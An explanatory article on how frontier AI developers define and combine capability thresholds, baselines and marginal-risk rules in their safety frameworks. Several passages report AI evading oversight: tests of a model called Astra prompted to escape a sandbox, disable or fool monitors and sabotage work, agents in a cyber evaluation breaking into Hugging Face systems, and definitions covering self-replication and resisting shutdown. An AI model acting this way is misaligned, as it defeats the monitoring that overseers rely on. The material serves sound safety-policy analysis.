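# Cumulative and incremental capability thresholds in frontier AI evaluation and release policy

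## What capability thresholds are for

A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in advance, at which an AI developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are policies that link them to tests, protective measures and decisions about release. The thresholds cover abilities that could contribute to harm on a very large scale, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems or automating AI research. Some thresholds depend on a single achievement and others on an accumulated set of abilities. Developers can also write rules based on how much a model has changed.

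Developers cannot fully predict what a new model will be able to do. Around the time of the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared this to a car industry in which every new car model had some chance of "spontaneously sprouting a new (and dangerous) power". Carmakers would have to check for such powers before each sale. They would also be wise to decide in advance what to do if they found one, because by then the car would be ready to ship.

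### The if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind these frameworks in 2023, described its general form in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release, or even development, until they are. The usual example is a model that can significantly help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The developer must put certain stated safeguards in place before releasing it.

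Those safeguards have two parts. The first is a set of defences that stop even a determined user from jailbreaking the model, which means finding patterns of dialogue that get round its training to refuse dangerous requests. The second is security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could train the refusals away. The developer must store the weights where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. In Karnofsky's version of the commitment, a developer that cannot manage this should neither deploy the model nor keep it, which in practice means pausing development when warning signs appear.

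Capability thresholds appeal partly because people who disagree about the future can accept the same rule. The rule requires safeguards only once a model has the dangerous ability, so someone who expects that next year also expects safeguards next year, and someone who thinks it will never happen expects to give up little beyond the cost of testing. The rule also helps a company plan, since security teams and reliable filters take time to build. Anthropic (2026) provides some evidence for this in a review of two and a half years of its own policy, which reported that the commitment had pushed the company to develop better filters for chemical and biological content.

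### One model, from threat to release

Suppose that a company has nearly finished a new model and that its framework contains the biological example. Work on the threshold began earlier, with a threat model, which is an account of how someone could use AI to cause severe harm. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and work back to what a model would have to contribute, or start from a model's abilities and work forward. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) recommends combining the two. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the biological case, few people have the skills to make a weapon, but an expert adviser could supply much of what a novice lacks. A model that could stand in for the adviser would greatly increase the number of people able to make one.

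The threshold is the point where that account becomes realistic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets it at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

To find out whether its model has this ability, the company would ideally recruit capable people without relevant expertise, give some of them the model and the others only textbooks and search engines, and see who succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, because success would mean releasing a weapon. Testers instead use proxy tests, which are easier to run than the real task and which they treat as evidence about it. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes several, from most to least expensive. Volunteers can attempt laboratory work that poses similar difficulties but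 uses a harmless organism. A human expert can play the part of a future model over a chat channel, so that researchers learn at which steps advice matters most and can turn the transcripts into automated questions. Or testers can ask the model biology and chemistry questions, which was the most common approach in 2024.

Answering questions is much easier than advising on a real project, so a model that fails a question test is probably below the threshold, but one that passes could be above or below it. A failure is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to draw out the model's abilities, which specialists call elicitation, because a different prompt, further training or access to tools can bring out abilities that a casual test misses.

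Someone then has to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends the safeguards that a model needs. Senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A cautious company also leaves a margin by acting when test results suggest that the threshold is near.

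A developer can still release a model that has crossed the threshold if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. The developer first adds the safeguards, which at Anthropic include classifiers that block dangerous content, access controls, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and security around the weights. It then decides whether the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards are applied, is acceptable for deployment or further training. The Frontier Model Forum treats this decision as a second threshold that follows the first. OpenAI, for instance, will not deploy a model at its High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

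In practice, developers have not always been able to tell whether a model has passed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its stricter set of safeguards, ASL-3, for some of its models. By the company's later account, its models had come to pass most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the level of risk remained unclear, especially because such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Where it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, record that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because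 testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The written thresholds require safeguards if a model has a given capability, but these companies followed a rule closer to applying safeguards unless they could show that the model lacked it, which is more cautious and takes effect sooner.

### Why ability, and why not computation or risk

A developer could tie safeguards to something other than a model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) briefly compares the options.

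A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. This is easy to measure, and so far more computation has correlated with greater ability. But improved algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less computation, so a small dangerous model could fall below the threshold while evaluators spent their time on large harmless ones. The Forum would use computation at most as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, though some legislators have written compute thresholds into law.

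At the other extreme, a developer using risk thresholds sets an explicit limit on estimated harm, usually as a probability together with a severity. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little history to draw on, and their systems may fail in ways nobody has seen. Someone would also have to decide how much expected harm is tolerable, and the Forum does not think developers should settle this among themselves.

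According to the Frontier Model Forum, capability thresholds became the most common kind because they are a compromise between thresholds based on computation and thresholds based on risk. A model's abilities are more closely related to harm than the amount of computation is, and they are easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe. But abilities alone leave out context, such as how people will use the system once it is available. Meta tried to address this in February 2025 with outcome thresholds. It names outcomes it considers intolerable, describes scenarios that lead to them, and assesses whether a model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. The Forum considers outcome thresholds another promising compromise.

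These reasons could still be right, but they are mostly about convenience and come from an association of the companies that have to do the measuring. The claim about measurement has held up less well than the rest. A year later, Anthropic wrote that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Capability can be easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe and still be hard to measure. The choice between kinds of threshold is also not strictly either-or, because a framework of the sort described above uses capability to start the process and a judgement about residual risk, generally without a number, to end it.

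### From one policy to twelve

The idea of a responsible scaling policy came from the Alignment Research Center, whose model-testing team, ARC Evals, later became the independent nonprofit METR. Anthropic was the first major company to adopt one. The first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023), took effect on 19 September of that year and took its structure from the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. AI Safety Levels (ASLs) began at ASL-1, for systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its current model at the time, at ASL-2. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build stronger models before it could meet the matching safety requirements. Anthropic acknowledged that the analogy was weak in one respect, because the highest biosafety levels cover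 existing pathogens, while the higher ASLs concerned systems that nobody had built. The company therefore defined one level ahead and left the rest for later.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, under which it scored models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that score was high or below. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework came out in May 2024. It listed capability levels and a range of possible safeguards but, as the Carnegie Endowment primer points out, did not specify which safeguards went with which level, so the company would decide case by case.

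Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the voluntary commitments in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. A threshold's definition may include capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards and the deployment setting, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached it. In the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous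 models and added that regulation would have to accompany it.

The first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three frameworks that existed before Seoul. The December 2025 edition, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), covers twelve: the original three and those of Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of the twelve, all but Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, contain capability thresholds. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI are among those that have thresholds but no such conditions. METR counts only whether a policy contains an element, so a vague threshold counts the same as an exact one.

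Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered on-device AI.

The three oldest frameworks remain the most important for understanding how thresholds work, and each has its own vocabulary.

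| Developer | Framework and version | Names of the levels | What the names mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Capability thresholds, with descriptive titles; AI Safety Levels, such as ASL-3 | Thresholds mark abilities; ASLs mark sets of safeguards |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | High; Critical | High amplifies existing routes to severe harm; Critical opens new ones |
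| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Tracked Capability Level (TCL); Critical Capability Level (CCL) | TCLs mark abilities that could lead to significant harm; CCLs mark those that could lead to severe harm |

Anthropic's terms cause the most confusion. Since October 2024, "ASL-3" has referred only to safeguards, but it sounds like a grade for a model, and people used it that way in 2023. Anthropic has also loosened what it commits to do when a model reaches a threshold. Since February 2026 it has separated what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to meet the recommendations alone. OpenAI's two levels are simpler. No model was rated at the upper level, Critical, until September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached it for cybersecurity. Version 2 of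 OpenAI's framework may be replaced soon, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was working on a revision.

### Two questions about construction

A capability threshold can depend on a single achievement or on an accumulated set. Suppose a model diagnoses failed experiments as well as a specialist but cannot plan the project around them. It would meet a threshold that requires any one expert ability, but not one that requires everything a novice would need from an adviser, so under the second threshold the developer could delay the safeguards. The second kind of threshold is cumulative, meaning that a model meets it through an accumulated total or a set of abilities. Google DeepMind's definition leans toward this kind, since METR quotes it as describing a critical capability level (CCL) as "the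 minimal set of capabilities" that a model needs to cause severe harm along a given path.

Rules also differ in whether they respond to a level reached or to a change since some earlier point. Suppose a company releases five models in a year, each slightly better than the last. The first was safely below the threshold, and no single step looks large enough to justify months of new testing. By the fifth release, the original assessment describes a model that nobody uses any more. An incremental trigger addresses this by requiring action once a model has changed by a given amount since a reference point, regardless of whether it has reached the threshold. The developer still has to choose the amount, the reference point and how to measure the change.

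## One achievement, alternatives or a full set of abilities

Most written thresholds join their conditions with "and" or "or". A model reaches a conjunctive ("and") threshold only by meeting all the conditions, while meeting any one is enough for a disjunctive ("or") threshold. The choice matters only for models that meet some but not all of the conditions.

Google DeepMind comes closest to stating this logic openly. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) derives the minimal set of abilities behind each CCL from an analysis of the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. If the set is minimal, removing any one ability closes the path, so a single path requires every ability in its set. But a model needs only one open path, so the paths are alternatives. If one path needs abilities A, B and C, and another needs A and D, the full condition is (A and B and C) or (A and D), and a model with only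 A and D meets it.

The form of a threshold also affects how hard it is to clear a model. A developer can show that a path is closed by showing that the model lacks one necessary ability, but must rule out every alternative to show that the model falls short of a disjunctive threshold. This is why testers look for bottlenecks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, hypothesises that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning hands-on laboratory skills, and all four of the company's tests for the High biological level concern that obstacle. The approach works only if the ability is necessary, and a skilled collaborator or other software might supply what the model lacks.

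### The thresholds as written

Seven thresholds from the three main frameworks show the range of forms.

| Developer and threshold | What reaching it involves | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL | Enough situational awareness and enough stealth | Conjunctive |
| Anthropic, known types of chemical and biological weapon | Helping people to create or obtain a weapon and to deploy it | Conjunctive |
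| Anthropic, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Heavy reliance, extensive access, autonomy and subterfuge | Conjunctive, and partly about use |
| OpenAI, High biological and chemical | Giving novices meaningful help to create known threats | Single condition |
| OpenAI, Critical biological and chemical | Enabling an expert to develop a novel threat, or completing the whole process without people | Disjunctive |
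| OpenAI, High cybersecurity | Removing bottlenecks, for instance by automating whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of flaws | Disjunctive and open-ended |
| OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | Exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or carrying out novel attacks from start to finish | Disjunctive, with a cumulative part |

Google defines situational awareness as the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which a model operates, and stealth as the ability to get round basic oversight mechanisms. A model reaches Google's stealth threshold when its instrumental reasoning, meaning its ability to work out which steps would serve a goal, gives it enough of both that Google "cannot rule out" a significant loss of human control. Requiring both is reasonable, because a model that recognises a monitor but cannot evade it is fairly safe, and one that could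 evade a monitor but does not know what is watching it would need luck to succeed. But "enough" is hard to interpret. A member of the research organisation GovAI complained in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the definition is vague and that it is not clear which tests would show whether a model meets it.

Google's misuse thresholds are harder to classify because they describe outcomes and list no abilities. A model reaches the cyber CCL if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to produce additional expected harm on a severe scale. The CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats is similar and concerns help to people or groups with low to medium resources. The minimal sets presumably exist in Google's threat models, but an outsider cannot tell from the framework whether a given model has a whole set or lacks one ability. An outsider also cannot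 easily separate this CCL from the TCL below it. The same GovAI reviewer pointed out that the two differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and that Google does not explain the boundary between them.

Anthropic's misalignment threshold has four conditions, two about how a model is used and two about its abilities. A model reaches the threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for both autonomous, goal-directed work and subterfuge, to the point where it could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic accordingly calls the items in its table capability or usage thresholds. A model could cross this threshold without any change to its weights if staff gave it access to more of the company's systems, and a test of its abilities would not detect the change. Anthropic's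 threshold for AI research offers two alternatives, one of which has two required parts.

OpenAI classifies a model as Critical in biology if it meets either of two conditions, which are joined by "OR" in capitals. The first is that the model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. The second is that, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention. Two very different kinds of system can therefore qualify. If OpenAI had written "and", a model that met the first condition but could not run laboratory equipment would have stayed below the threshold.

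The Critical cyber threshold has a similar structure, but one of its two alternatives is itself cumulative. A model meets that alternative if, with tools but without human help, it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) at every level of severity and write working exploits (methods of taking advantage of those flaws) across "many" well-defended critical systems in real use. The model must therefore succeed repeatedly and on different systems, though OpenAI gives no number for "many". The other alternative is closer to a single achievement, since it requires the model to plan new kinds of attack on well-defended targets and carry them out from start to finish, when a person has supplied only a broad goal.

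OpenAI defined the lower cyber level, High, more open-endedly. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, "including by" automating complete operations against reasonably hardened targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. These are only examples, so a model could in principle qualify in a way that OpenAI did not name. Both examples, however, involve automation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that AI might massively boost human attackers before it automates anything, which would already be frightening. The general clause about bottlenecks might cover that case, depending on how it is interpreted.

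### Abilities that matter in combination

A framework with a separate threshold for each category treats the categories as alternatives, so a model needs stronger safeguards if it is dangerous in biology, cybersecurity or AI research. The framework will not cover a harm that depends on moderate ability in two categories at once unless it explicitly includes that combination.

Alongside its High cyber threshold, OpenAI notes that a model with both this level of cyber ability and long-range autonomy might bypass the technical safeguards that constrain it, such as monitoring services and sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running software. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk. Long-range autonomy here means carrying out a long sequence of actions, sufficient to realise a High-level threat, without human direction. Each ability makes the other more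 dangerous, because a model needs the cyber skill to get past the safeguards and the autonomy to do so without a person directing it.

The note appears in OpenAI's description of the risk and does not alter the threshold. Long-range autonomy is one of five research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting High or Critical levels. If a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked category, the company must prepare a report on safeguards against misalignment. The combination thus affects what OpenAI must do after a model crosses a threshold, but not whether the model crosses one.

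Events in 2026 gave the warning some support. Agents running a cyber evaluation at OpenAI broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model involved because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. When OpenAI later justified its safeguards for using Astra internally, it cited both the model's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously.

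Another research category, autonomous replication and adaptation, is cumulative by definition. It covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources to maintain and expand its operations, and commit illegal acts that "collectively constitute causing severe harm". "Collectively" may apply to the whole list of abilities or only to the illegal acts, but no single act has to be severe on either reading. On the second reading, many small crimes could add up to a severe harm.

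The definition also excludes harm that requires abilities OpenAI tracks elsewhere. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but it leaves some dangers uncovered. For example, a model might be able to keep itself running by stealing computing time, using hacking skills slightly below the High level. Its hacking would be too weak for the cyber threshold, and its replication would fall outside the definition because it depends on hacking.

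To put the same gap in numbers, suppose evaluators score cyber skill and autonomy from 0 to 10 and set each threshold at 8, assuming in each case that the model is weak in the other ability. Suppose also that a model scoring 7 in both can break out of its sandbox and stay out. This model crosses neither threshold, so a scorecard shows two near misses. Lowering both thresholds to 7 would catch it, but would also catch a model that scores 7 and 1, which cannot escape this way. A better policy would keep both thresholds at 8 and add a third condition, which a model meets by scoring at least 7 in both. Although this condition requires both abilities, adding it makes the policy stricter because it is another way to trigger the policy.

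Writing such a condition for every combination would take a lot of work. OpenAI's three tracked and five research categories make 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, most of them probably of no interest, and each would need its own threat model. Anthropic builds one important combination into the definition of its misalignment threshold. Google says that risk assessment must include abilities that cut across its categories, such as agency, tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding, but it sets no levels for them individually. Otherwise, the frameworks rely on someone noticing that two results just short of their thresholds should be considered together.

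### A task with five steps

Even within one category, a model can pass a test of every part of a task and still usually fail at the whole task. For example, a task might have five necessary steps, and a model might succeed at each one 80% of the time. The model would pass all five component tests if the pass mark were 75%. But if success at each step is independent of the others, it would complete the whole task only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

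The completion rate also rises steeply with the success rate on each step. At 50% per step the model completes the task about 3% of the time, at 90% about 59%, and at 95% about 77%. Raising the per-step rate from 80% to 95% more than doubles the completion rate. Someone who tests only the complete task may therefore see almost no success for several versions of a model and then a rapid rise.

Failures at different steps of a task are often not independent, though it is convenient to assume they are. Consider a model that passes each step of a five-step task on 80% of attempts. If one weakness causes every failure, the same attempts fail at every step, and the model completes the whole task 80% of the time. If each step instead fails on a different fifth of the attempts, every attempt fails at some step and the model never completes the task. Scores of 80% on each step are therefore compatible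 with any score from 0% to 80% on the whole task.

Recovery from mistakes also matters. If the model can notice a failed step and retry it once with the same odds, its success rate rises to 96% per step and about 82% for the whole task. If a person reliably does one of the steps instead, the original 33% rises to 41%. Where attempts take little effort, 33% may be enough, since five independent attempts give about an 86% chance of at least one success. So passing every component test does not show that a model can do the whole task, but a mediocre result on the whole task is weak reassurance if the attacker can retry or get help.

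The same arithmetic applies within individual tests, so a low score on a conjunctive test can reflect quite a lot of knowledge. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 322 virology questions, each with four to ten statements, and gives credit only when the model selects every true statement and no false one. Someone who judged each statement correctly 80% of the time would get about 26% of six-statement questions right, if the judgements were independent. The 36 virology experts who took the test averaged 22.1%.

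The UK AI Security Institute tested two component abilities that could help Astra hide misbehaviour from monitors. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also obeyed instructions constraining its written reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could enable it to evade monitoring, but it had not tested whether Astra could actually do so and made no claim about whether it could.

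OpenAI tested the full set of abilities together by instructing Astra to misbehave while it worked on ordinary tasks. In one experiment, Astra had to get past a sandbox and disable a test monitor during a coding job. It sometimes fooled a monitor that read only its written reasoning, especially when Astra was set to reason briefly, but it never fooled one that saw the full record. In another, Astra solved hard mathematics problems during coding work and had to conceal this, and the monitor with the full record always caught it. In a third experiment, however, some of Astra's prompted sabotage got past a monitor that saw the full record. The component results had correctly indicated a danger, but no one could have predicted from them which monitor would work in which setting.

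### Requiring all, accepting any or taking an average

Evaluators usually need one answer from several test results. They can require a pass on every test, accept a pass on any one test, or average the scores into an index. Here are three imaginary models on the five-step task, with a pass mark of 70%.

| Model | Scores on the five steps | Passes all? | Passes any? | Average | Completes the task |
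|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 80, 80, 80, 80, 80 | Yes | Yes | 80 | 33% |
| Lopsided | 95, 95, 95, 95, 15 | No | Yes | 79 | 12% |
| Specialist | 90, 40, 40, 40, 40 | No | Yes | 50 | 2% |

The even and lopsided models have nearly the same average, although the even model completes the task almost three times as often. Four excellent scores keep the lopsided model's average up despite the step at which it nearly always fails. An index can also hide a high score. If the 90 in the bottom row were for an ability that is dangerous by itself, an average of 50 would not show it.

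Requiring a pass on every test suits a harm that needs every ability, but each added test is another chance to miss a dangerous model. Suppose a model has all five abilities, and each test independently has a 10% chance of failing to detect the one it measures. The model will pass all five tests only 59% of the time, so a rule that requires all five will miss it 41% of the time. Such a rule rarely gives false alarms. If two tests each have a 10% chance of a false positive, and their errors are independent, both will give one only 1% of the time.

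When meeting any one of several alternative conditions is enough to cross a threshold, each added condition makes a false positive more likely. If a model meets neither of two conditions, and each test has an independent 10% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). With ten such tests, it is about 65%. These figures are lower if the tests tend to make the same mistakes. A company that adds alternatives to catch more dangers should expect to spend more time on harmless models, unless its tests also improve.

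Tests are often several noisy measurements of the same ability, and averaging their scores is then the right choice because random errors partly cancel. An average should not be used when the tests measure separate abilities that a person would need together, because being very good at one step does not make up for a step the model cannot do.

OpenAI's biology tests for Astra fall between these cases. Astra scored above OpenAI's indicative mark for the High threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution. Astra would also have counted as High under a rule requiring any one test, but not under a rule requiring all four. Averaging would have given the same result as OpenAI's decision, because Astra's scores were on average about 1.4 times their indicative marks, even though it reached only 84% of the mark on the test it failed. All four tests concern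 laboratory skills and troubleshooting, so it is defensible to count them as overlapping measurements of one bottleneck. However, the count of three treats refusals to answer as correct answers, in case safety training was hiding what the model knew. On the unadjusted scores, only two of the four results are above the mark.

The model passed none of the four tests for the Critical biological level, so the three rules agree. But the threshold can be met in either of two ways, and the tests provide better evidence about one than the other. All four require the model to predict biological properties or changes that matter for novel design. Failing them is evidence that the model cannot help an expert create something new. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot complete the whole process for a regulated threat without human intervention, because that process need not involve any new design.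 OpenAI says it is working to expand the assessment to additional risk pathways.

ExploitBench, one of OpenAI's cyber tests, is an index that makes an exception for complete success. It contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, and a grader checks for 16 signs of progress on each, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. The score for a vulnerability is the share of those signs that the model shows at least once in five attempts, and the benchmark averages these shares. However, if any attempt ends with arbitrary code execution, the vulnerability gets full credit. This exception is sensible because skipped intermediate signs don't matter once an attack works. The average is still ambiguous, since a score near 50% could come from complete success on about half of the vulnerabilities, or from eight signs of progress on every one without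 a working attack. Astra's score of 100% avoids this ambiguity because it requires full credit on every vulnerability.

### One demonstration or accumulated evidence

The best argument for basing a threshold on a single end-to-end demonstration is that it leaves little to dispute. OpenAI reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Nobody has to weigh each step or guess whether the steps would work together. Success with newly discovered flaws is also harder to attribute to memory. OpenAI suspects that exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded by using a different published flaw that it recalled.

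A threshold based on one complete feat gives late warning, because by the time a model performs the feat, the model already exists and staff may have been using it for weeks. Failure to perform the feat is also weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, unless the elicitation was thorough. In biology, nobody can run the real demonstration, so developers have to assemble evidence from tests of its parts. Developers could get earlier warning by setting the required feat well below the catastrophic one. This is reasonable in cybersecurity, where a harmless target can closely resemble a real one, but the developer then has to argue about how far the easier feat is from the harmful one.

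Accumulated evidence can give earlier warning because component abilities usually improve before a model can combine them reliably. But people can dispute which abilities belong in the set, what score counts as having one, and how many are enough. A company that wants to release a model can nearly always find a component that looks weak. Even reasonable updates to the tests can change the result. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three High biology tests that Astra passed, because models may now score too well on them for the results to be informative. If it retired them without replacements, Astra's record would change from three out of four to one out of two, even though its abilities had stayed the same.

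Choosing the set of abilities and the rule for combining results before testing begins would answer part of this objection. A developer could also treat a model with most of a dangerous set as over the threshold unless it can show which necessary ability is missing and why nobody could supply it. That would produce more false alarms, which some companies would consider unreasonable when the evidence is uncertain.

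The two kinds of evidence can also serve different purposes, roughly as they did in OpenAI's handling of Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that evaluations and expert assessments had left it unable to rule out Critical cyber ability. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence, including complete attacks on a browser and an operating system, and it declared that Astra met the threshold. Even then the finding was partly cumulative, because the chosen wording referred to "many" hardened systems and no single attack could establish that.

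## What the model is compared with

Many thresholds concern what a model adds, such as extra help for a novice or extra expected harm. To apply one, a developer must first choose a baseline, meaning the tools it assumes people would have without the model. Some thresholds need no baseline. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, for example, depends on what a model can do by itself.

The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose that 10% of novices complete a difficult laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 25% with last year's best AI model and 30% with a new one. The new model triples the success rate compared with the 2021 tools, but adds five percentage points compared with last year's model. It seems to need strong safeguards under the first comparison but to make little difference under the second.

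### Baselines fixed in the past

For its High biological threshold, OpenAI compares models with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the threshold if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from "unlimited access" to those tools. Assuming unlimited access makes the comparison fairly demanding.

OpenAI also gives 2021 as an example date when it explains which dangers it tracks at all. One of its five criteria is that a harm must be "net new", meaning people could not cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools and without frontier AI. If OpenAI counted current models among the existing tools, a danger would stop being net new once one widely available model made it possible, and the company could then stop tracking it.

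Google uses a world without generative AI as the baseline for all its misuse thresholds. It explains this in a footnote to the word "additional" where it refers to additional expected harm.

Anthropic states a baseline for only one of its two weapons thresholds, the one for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it for work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic explains "otherwise" with the example of a world "with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". The threshold for known weapons refers to significant help without saying what the help is compared with.

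OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so any help it could give a weapons team is part of Anthropic's baseline but counts as added help under the other two baselines. The difference is probably small compared with what 2026 models can do. A baseline with no date could cause more trouble. OpenAI's High cyber threshold refers to removing "existing bottlenecks", and someone could argue that a new model cannot remove a bottleneck that other companies' models have already removed.

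Fixed baselines become harder to use as they age. A company that runs a trial against the tools of 2021 has to recreate them, and search engines now return answers written by AI. If it lets the comparison group use today's internet, it unintentionally changes the baseline. Once every new frontier model is far above the baseline, the comparison shows that all of them need safeguards but gives little evidence of whether the latest is more dangerous than the one before.

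Defences also change, and a comparison limited to the attacker's tools would leave that out. Google cites automated cyber-defence and social adaptation as reasons not to recommend costlier security for models that reach its cyber threshold.

### Comparisons with other companies' models

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available models already pose. Its baseline rises whenever another company releases a more capable or less protected model. OpenAI and Google use fixed baselines to help decide whether a model has reached a threshold, then consider rivals' models when deciding how much protection it needs. A model can therefore count as dangerous under the fixed baseline and still get weaker safeguards because of what rivals have released.

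OpenAI's framework has a clause for the case where another developer creates or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires of itself, but only under three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
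- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support this.

When OpenAI introduced the clause, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could permit this, although OpenAI would adjust the safeguards, not the threshold, and would still have to meet the three conditions.

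The third condition prevents one kind of race to the bottom, since two companies that both follow it cannot keep undercutting each other. But it still lets the least careful developer set the minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 9 out of 10 and a rival's scored 3, OpenAI could lower its own to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. Only the first condition could prevent this, and it depends on OpenAI's own estimate of risk.

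OpenAI also considers rivals in its routine decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it takes into account the "baseline risk from other deployments". The three conditions apply only when OpenAI lowers the safeguards it requires, and outsiders could find it hard to tell whether it had done that or had routinely judged the existing safeguards sufficient.

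Google makes a similar allowance with fewer procedural steps. When deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider whether another company's public model has reached the same level with less effective safeguards, because releasing its own model would then be less likely to increase risk. It may also relax its recommended security for model weights if other public models have similar abilities and weaker security. Google does not list rivals' models as a factor in judging deployment safeguards for models that could automate AI research or escape human control. This is sensible, since another company having a dangerous system would not make one inside Google any safer.

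Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems pose relatively less risk, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the company finds that systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly with this argument, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors in its periodic Risk Report. It must also explain how the comparison affected the decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to raise awareness and encourage regulation.

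The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, normally approve these reports. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, must also approve the report.

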